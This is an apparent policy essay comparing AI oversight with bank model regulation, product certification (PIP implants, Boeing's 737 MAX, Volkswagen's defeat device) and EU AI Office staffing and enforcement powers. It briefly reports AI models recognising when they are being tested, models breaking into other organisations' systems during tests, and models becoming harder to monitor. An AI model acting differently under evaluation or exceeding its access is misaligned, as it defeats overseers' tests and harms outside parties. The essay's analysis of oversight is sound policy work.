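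Accountants have worried since the 1970s about an "expectation gap". An auditor promises reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect a reader's decisions. But many people think a clean audit means there is no fraud and the company is healthy. When a company with clean accounts fails, they conclude that the auditor must have failed too. Sometimes they are right, as at Enron, but a company can also publish accurate accounts shortly before it goes bankrupt.

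Auditors can narrow this gap by doing better work or by explaining the limits of their work. Explaining the limits is convenient for auditors, because they can cite every limit in their defence when something goes wrong. But Wirecard's investors reasonably expected an auditor to check whether the company's money was in the bank.

The gap is likely to be wider for AI. Readers of accounts at least know that an audit is about money. Someone who hears that a CV-screening tool has "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditor looked at fairness or only at security. AI auditors also lack an agreed standard of materiality. A financial auditor might decide that errors below 5% of profit don't matter, but there is no such threshold for the CV tool's six-point gap.

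### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less. The first international rules, known as Basel I, sorted loans into broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each, so a loan to a financially strong manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a weak one.

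Basel II let large banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. A lower estimate lowers the requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so banks were under more outside control than the CV tool's vendor was.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined German banks' move to model-based regulation after 2007. Banks moved their loans one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. The same manufacturer could therefore have a loan at one bank where the default estimate affected capital requirements and a loan at another where it did not. Both banks were estimating the manufacturer's chance of default that year, so their estimates should have been about equal.

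For the same firm in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't, which cut the requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet losses and interest rates on the loans with lower estimates were similar or higher. The banks seem to have charged borrowers for risks that they left out of their estimates to the supervisor. If the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

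Banks that were short of capital, and so had more incentive to report low estimates, reported lower ones. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse where the rules gave banks more discretion. The bias was larger in loans made after the reform than in loans from the year before it, so banks were not simply lowering their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible, though in all of them the banks ended up less able to absorb losses.

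In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) used a similar method in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same loan, especially if the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

The link between banks' capital and their estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. They made this comparison because cautious banks might simply hold more capital and also make more pessimistic estimates. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans.

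The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans. It found that default estimates differed by at most one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third. Slides on the same research give a maximum change of 20%.

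Firestone and Rezende (2013) found in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* that nine large American banks often disagreed about the risk of the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement may therefore be honest rather than an attempt to understate risk. However, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* presents evidence that banks under-report their trading risk most when they are short of capital and when the whole financial system is under strain.

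### The output floor

Regulators let banks keep using their own risk models but limited how far the models can lower a bank's capital requirement. Under the "output floor" in the later Basel rules, a bank's models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives (Banking Perspectives, *Basel IV Requires Serious US Review*, 2018).

The floor applies to total risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments after adjusting each for its risk. If the standard method gives €1 billion and the bank's models give €500 million, the bank must use €725 million, or 72.5% of the standard figure. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €58 million instead of €40 million. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

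The floor works even if the supervisor can't tell which estimates are wrong. But it also penalises a bank whose low risk estimates are correct, and it still lets a bank understate its risk somewhat, as long as the bank stays above the floor.

AI rules could similarly let a developer's own tests justify lighter safeguards against theft or misuse, but only down to a minimum that applies whatever the tests show. Setting that minimum would be harder than in banking, where regulators could use a percentage of the result from an existing standard method.

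### How banks are expected to check their models

American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation, which a bank would normally start before it first uses a model. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they would work roughly like this:

1. *Conceptual soundness.* The validators examine the design, the data and the assumptions. They might ask why the model uses only data from years when the economy was growing.
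2. *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predictions with events. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.
3. *Ongoing monitoring.* They watch for changes in customers, products or markets that could make the model less accurate.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validators don't protect the bank if nobody acts on their findings. Internal audit checks whether the validators did their work rigorously, and generally shouldn't repeat it.

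A vendor could already apply most of this to the CV tool. Outcomes analysis would be the hardest part, because an employer learns how the people it hired perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they reject.

The guidance puts little legal pressure on banks. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also places more weight on the quality of the validators' review than on their position in the organisation. That gives banks useful flexibility, but the German evidence suggests that incentives can affect even models that have passed a formal review.

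The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies that issued the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. So the industry with the most experience of checking models has no specific guidance from these agencies on the kind of model that frontier developers build.

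### What accounting has and AI lacks

Accounting has settled standards. Two accountants may disagree about when a company should count a sale, but they have a rulebook for deciding. Europe is still writing most of its standards for hiring tools, and standards for frontier AI are further behind. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as nascent.

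Accounts also use one unit, such as dollars, so an auditor can add an error in sales to an error in stock. For frontier models, there is no sensible way to add a risk of cyberattack to a risk of theft.

Underestimates of risk may be even harder to detect at AI developers than at banks. Loan defaults are easy to count, and thousands happen every year, yet Behn and colleagues needed confidential records of individual loans to show that banks were underestimating them. An AI developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may produce no such record until the catastrophe happens.

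Investors mostly want accurate accounts because they lose money on false ones, but shareholders can be slow to question a company whose share price is rising, as Enron's were. Fewer people have a similar stake in accurate assessments of AI. Employers who buy the CV tool don't bear the loss when it wrongly rejects someone. A frontier developer's investors could lose money in a disaster, but much of the damage would fall on other people, and the investors gain if the company releases its models sooner. Governments could create some demand for accurate assessments as customers. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence.

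Liability is the one feature of financial oversight that AI partly has. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and this covers what a developer writes about safety in its filings, such as Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Discrimination law can reach an employer that uses a biased hiring tool. But no executive has to personally certify a model's safety tests under threat of prison, as the heads of listed companies do with their accounts. An AI auditor that approves bad work may lose clients or face a lawsuit under its contract. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had about 85,000 staff worldwide and lost its business within a year of Enron's collapse.

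## What does product safety regulation show?

For decades, companies have had to show that implants, aircraft and cars are safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products do. But some of the worst failures in product safety involved products that outside reviewers had approved. Courts and investigators have since worked out what those reviewers examined and what they missed.

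### Self-declaration, private certification and agency approval

Under self-declaration, the manufacturer checks its own product against the law, signs a declaration and starts selling. EU law allows this for toasters and simple bandages. Under private certification, the manufacturer must first satisfy a testing organisation, which it usually chooses and pays. EU law requires this for breast implants. Under agency approval, a public body examines the evidence and decides whether the product can be sold, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for high-risk medical devices.

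Self-declaration is quick and cheap, and it works tolerably well when mistakes are minor or show up soon after sale. Private certification adds an outside check, but the certifier depends on its clients' fees. An agency may also charge fees, as the FDA does, but manufacturers can't switch to a more lenient agency. Agencies can be slow, and some save time by handing much of the work back to the manufacturer.

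The EU's AI Act takes its structure from self-declaration, which covers the CV-screening tool, and private certification, which covers some biometric systems.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system in 1997. In March 2004 TÜV also certified the implant's design, which specified a gel from the supplier Nusil. But PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone since October 2002. The French health agency discovered this during an inspection in March 2010, and the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

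The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) reports that TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that time, according to the German court that referred the case, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

PIP's records would have revealed that it was using unapproved gel. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, relied on findings that PIP bought no Nusil, the approved gel, in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but didn't fake any purchases of Nusil. The French courts also found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, which is hard to reconcile with the German account. On either account, nobody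 compared the amount of gel with the number of implants.

PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking the supplier, Nusil, how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. Its legal argument has some support, because the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

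That rule has a weakness because a certifier that checks little will rarely find such evidence. TÜV argued in the French case that reported ruptures of PIP's implants had been about average until late 2009, so complaints would not have alerted it either.

The Cour de cassation nevertheless agreed that TÜV had breached its duties, since the missing gel was an obvious anomaly. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) had accepted claims from 13,456 women. The Cour de cassation overturned the award of damages because it covered implants from April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent the matter to a court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further French rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make such inspections.

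An AI assessor could make the same mistake by reading a provider's account of its training data without checking it against the data the provider bought or collected. The AI Act doesn't require any of a notified body's periodic audits to be unannounced.

### Devices approved first in Europe or first in America

PIP is one case of fraud, so it can't show whether private certifiers generally let through more dangerous products than an agency does. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers a broader sample of 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received EU approval between 2005 and 2010, and tracks safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

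Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2 times. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

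The comparison is an imperfect test of the two systems. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that the United States had not approved, and their makers may never have applied. Companies may also launch products in Europe earlier in development, when more faults remain to be found. In addition, an alert does not necessarily mean that someone was injured.

The data were also hard to get. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011) had called a comparison of absolute recall rates unfeasible, because manufacturers and notified bodies settle EU approvals privately and nobody published the total number. Hwang and colleagues had to build their list from press releases and company announcements, which favours high-profile devices. A later review, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, mentions an e-mail in which a notified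 body was described as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and in which that body regarded clinical data as commercially sensitive.

Europe's system got medical devices to patients sooner. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap between European and American approval as 36 months for devices that went through a full new application under America's strictest procedure, and one month for those that took a much lighter route.

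*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines the tradeoff between earlier access and better evidence for coronary stents, the tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. From 2004 to 2013, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved.

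Grennan and Town's model suggests that the EU would have gained from requiring trials at least 16 to 17 months longer, and that American policy was close to the best available. Both systems required evidence that a stent was safe, so the study could compare them only on the evidence they required that it worked. The result is therefore of little use for predicting what happens under weaker safety checks, and it may not hold for other products.

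They also found that European doctors learned from the American trials but learned almost nothing from using stents on their own patients, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. They estimate that the overall benefit would have risen by 15% to 18% if monitoring after sale had been as informative as a trial, at no extra cost. AI regulators also hope to learn from products in use, but an employer that never records whom the CV tool rejected, and why, will learn almost nothing from using it.

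### What stricter rules cost

*The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* traces the EU's current Medical Device Regulation to public anger over PIP and a faulty hip implant. The regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, requires more clinical evidence and made every notified body reapply for its authorisation. Notified bodies must also carry out an unannounced audit of each manufacturer they supervise at least once every five years.

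The EU therefore increased the work for each certificate while cutting the number of organisations that could issue one. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) show how slowly capacity recovered. Team-NB is the notified bodies' own association, and its figures for applications and certificates are running totals for its members, who issued about four-fifths of all certificates.

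| End of year | Authorised notified bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Notified bodies refuse some applications, which explains part of the gap between applications and certificates, but the process is also slow. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that when a certificate covers both the quality system and the product, 60% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months and another 29% take 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers account for part of the delay, since they have the file for 58% of the time on average.

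According to the European Commission, the EU extended the deadlines for older devices partly to avoid shortages. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission that found more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges. Companies also became less inclined to launch in Europe first, according to an analysis cited in *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation*.

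The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* summarises the Commission's evaluation as finding that the rules were making devices safer and the system more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, also lists delays in patients' access to devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically according to their risk.

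This experience supports the EU's caution about certifiers in Recital 125 of the AI Act, at least on timing. If lawmakers had required a notified body for every hiring and credit tool from the start, they would probably have created the same queue. The AI Act will also add to the work of medical-device certifiers. The Commission wanted to take medical devices out of most of the Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them in.

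### Aircraft: an agency that delegates to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization:

1. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which set out the rules that apply to each part of the aircraft and how it will show that the part meets them.
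2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
3. For delegated plans, a special unit inside the company decides on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence is good enough. The members of this unit stay on the company's payroll.
4. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

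Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

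So people inside the company found the fault, and the failure was in reporting it. The FAA had little chance of finding it independently because it relied on the same people for information.

There are also serious arguments for delegating safety checks to manufacturers. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Deaths on American passenger airlines had been very rare for years under delegation. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best, and the usual argument for internal checking of AI is similarly that developers know their own systems best.

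Congress reformed delegation instead of ending it. Under a law of December 2020, the FAA must approve each person who acts for it inside a company, and managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates decisions on new safety-critical systems. These changes helped, but an expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, for instance through decisions on pay.

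The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in 2025. That September it also let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had taken this task away from Boeing in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA would do the sign-offs in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust gradually, because the FAA can compare its own results with Boeing's.

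### Cars: Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official American emissions tests. In the tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The pattern is public and always the same so that results are comparable. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

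The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean and wanted to show European carmakers that clean diesels were possible. It paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions-measuring equipment in the boot.

The team published its results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator, so faulty equipment or a broken car was unlikely to explain the results.

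Researchers found the problem but couldn't make Volkswagen explain it. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Repeating the official emissions test would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, however honest and skilled the tester. The results were accurate, but the cars behaved differently during the test than on the road. American regulators responded by adding tests that carmakers couldn't predict, and the EU began requiring tests on real roads in 2017.

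AI models can recognise tests too, as newer Claude models sometimes did in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can have this problem. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or study records of real use. Neither is fully equivalent to testing a car on the road, because nobody can responsibly let a model attempt a real attack to see what it does.

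### Underwriters Laboratories: certification that buyers wanted

Private certification can also develop without a law requiring it. In 1893 American insurers, worried about fires from new electric lighting, sent an engineer called William Merrill to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a small laboratory with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903.

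Insurers lost money when a certified product caught fire, so they wanted strict tests. Manufacturers wanted the UL mark because insurers, and later shops and builders, asked for it. UL also inspects factories without warning, which PIP's certifier never did, to check that new products still match the sample it tested.

Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' money, so UL now has the conflict of interest common to certifiers paid by the companies they assess. Demand for certification is no longer purely voluntary, because many local building codes and federal workplace rules require certified equipment. It is hard to say how many fires UL has prevented, since wiring, building methods and fire services all improved over the same period.

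Private certification responded quickly to the dangers of hoverboards (self-balancing scooters), but only after battery fires had burned people's homes. After a series of these fires in late 2015, large retailers stopped selling hoverboards. UL produced a standard for their electrical systems within months, and the US consumer safety agency warned companies to meet it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

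These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each design fails. Most certified implants and aircraft are safe. The cases are better evidence of how checks fail, and they support several of the same conclusions.

The checks that worked used evidence the company had not prepared. The West Virginia team measured exhaust on the road, and UL's inspectors pick products off the production line. By contrast, TÜV saw what PIP chose to show on days PIP knew about in advance, and the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. The source of the evidence mattered more than whether the checker was public or private, since the FAA is a public agency and failed badly.

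The checker, or whoever it worked for, also needed a reason to care about the result. UL's early backers were insurers, who paid for fire damage. Boeing's authorised staff, by contrast, could expect trouble at work if they delayed the aircraft.

Someone then needed the power to stop sales. California's regulator could refuse to approve the next year's cars, and that power achieved more in a few weeks than the published study had in a year. The clear legal limit also helped, because nobody could argue that 35 times the legal amount of pollution was a matter of interpretation.

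### Where AI differs

Findings about an AI system can be out of date soon after the test, whereas a toaster stays as it was when it left the factory. Changes to AI are also harder to spot. A UL inspector can see that a cable is thinner than the sample's, but a small change to a model may alter its behaviour in ways that nobody notices without repeating the tests.

Most physical products also have one main use. A stent holds an artery open, and a trial can measure whether it does. But people use a frontier model to write software, discuss their health and plan experiments, and no approval test could cover all of that. The CV tool is much closer to an ordinary product because it has one job, which an assessor can test directly.

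The largest difference is probably that AI lacks settled tests. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues urged EU lawmakers to turn the draft AI Act's vague concepts into verifiable criteria. West Virginia's researchers could compare their readings with a legal limit, but no legal limit yet exists for the CV tool's six-point gap.

UL began testing nine years before it published its first standard, so assessors can start before the rules are perfect. But UL could learn from fires, which are frequent, visible and expensive for insurers. Tests for the worst failures of frontier models have to be good before the first accident.

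## How do a supervisor's staff, budget and powers change what it can achieve?

The regulators who made Volkswagen confess had legal powers and a laboratory that could test its cars. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had strong legal powers over frontier AI models. National authorities in the EU will enforce the rules for most other high-risk systems, including the CV-screening tool. How much the Commission and the national authorities can do depends on how many skilled people they have and how they use them.

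### The mandate under the AI Act

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each EU state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. The state must give them adequate money, equipment and staff. The staff must have in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Every two years the state reports to the Commission on these resources and on whether they are adequate.

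The article sets no minimum budget or number of inspectors, and the government that decides the budget also writes the assessment. The Commission can take a state to court for breaking EU law, but such cases are slow, and judges would struggle to say how many inspectors are enough.

States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A year later, Denmark had still not settled who would supervise the Act's transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The government's bill had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who spotted an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danish industry was unhappy too, because companies can't postpone compliance until parliament is ready. The digital-rights group epicenter.works argues that enforcement has gaps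 where states lack national laws, and that authorities cannot do their jobs without powers and resources.

An authority that does exist can demand documents and data, and source code if those prove insufficient. The Act caps its fines at three levels:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, such as social scoring
- €15 million or 3% for breaking the duties on high-risk systems
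- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information

For large companies the higher figure is the cap. For small and medium-sized ones it is the lower figure.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can proceed in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information. Refusal is punishable in itself, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. During an investigation the Commission can also interview the developer's staff, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.
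2. If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a serious risk, it evaluates the model itself. It can require access to the model for this and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also has a scientific panel to advise it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, with experience in fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. They advise on how to evaluate models, which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and how national authorities can work together. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the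 AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel gives the Commission skills it would find hard to hire. But its members can't order a developer to do anything, and advisers with other jobs can't replace full-time investigators.

### How many people does the Commission have?

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ because they cover different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher figure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, she said the whole office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Other units have different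 jobs, such as promoting AI and robotics research.

In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff at the EU's AI Office, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200. The office has grown since then. McNeil reports that in July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53, partly to centralise enforcement and partly to run a sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Some of the 38 may also be counted in the 53.

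AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 staff by 2030, more than four times the current 36. The signatories of a different open letter, described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their tests turned out, because they say the Act's most demanding duties rest on those declarations. The ability to verify seems a better target than a headcount, since an office could hire 160 people and still have nobody who can rerun a developer's tests.

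Comparisons with other overseers suggest that the present staff is small. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so a unit of 36 has little more than one person per company. METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks. A public authority would probably also have to pay for the kind of computing that OpenAI gave METR for free. The AI Office's budget is €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, has more than six times as much.

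### Pay and hiring

A bigger budget wouldn't immediately produce more experts. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that AI Office jobs were advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes. That is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so it can't offer much more to the few people it most needs.

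Pay is only part of the recruitment problem. Hiring at the EU AI Office took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and an informal wish to balance 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its setup began. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has since filled it.

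The office has still attracted some strong people, including a former Google employee and a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute. Some experts will accept lower pay because they think the work matters, or because at a regulator they can see evidence from several companies. Hiring faster and from more nationalities would probably help as much as raising salaries, and would cost less.

### The first requests and the planned investigations

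The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

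Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

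The main legal question is whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, more staff wouldn't help the Commission, because its powers would be weakest at the stage where some of the year's worst incidents happened.

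METR published its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack by early September, months before any formal EU investigation could open. An outside group with a company's cooperation can move faster than an authority that must respect the company's rights of defence and expect a challenge in court. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed, and nobody has to act on its findings.

### Expertise without powers

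The UK AI Security Institute's strengths are the opposite of the Commission's. Transformer reports that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and that it started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's budget. It can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved to the Institute in 2025.

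No law lets the institute demand a model or order a fix, but developers have changed their safeguards after its reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also tests frontier models through voluntary agreements. In 2025 its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent that an attacker could have combined to take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

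A regulator would have struggled to draft an order in that time. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't fine them. But OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed as much as CAISI did, because the flaws threatened its customers. A developer has less reason to cooperate if the remedy is to delay a profitable launch, and it can refuse testers access next time. Voluntary testing therefore works well for finding and fixing faults that embarrass the developer, but it is much less dependable when the developer would rather leave a fault alone.

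One option is to keep the expertise and the powers in separate bodies but let the regulator use the testers' results. Developers might then become as guarded with the testers as they are with the regulator. That risk seems worth taking when faults are serious, because testers who can't report them to anyone with power have few ways to protect the public.

### The odds of catching a faulty system

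In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people decide whether to break the law by weighing their gain against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. The same approach gives a rough idea of what a given number of inspectors can achieve. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a national authority has ten inspectors who each work 200 days a year, and an inspection takes 40 days of inspector time. The authority can carry out 10 × 200 ÷ 40 = 50 inspections a year. If it chooses at random among 2,000 high-risk systems, each has a 2.5% chance of being inspected that year. If inspecting a faulty system reveals the fault 60% of the time, the authority has a 2.5% × 60% = 1.5% chance of catching a particular faulty system each year.

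If the fine is €15 million, the company's expected loss is 1.5% of that, or €225,000. A company that gains more than €225,000 a year by leaving the fault alone has a financial reason to do so.

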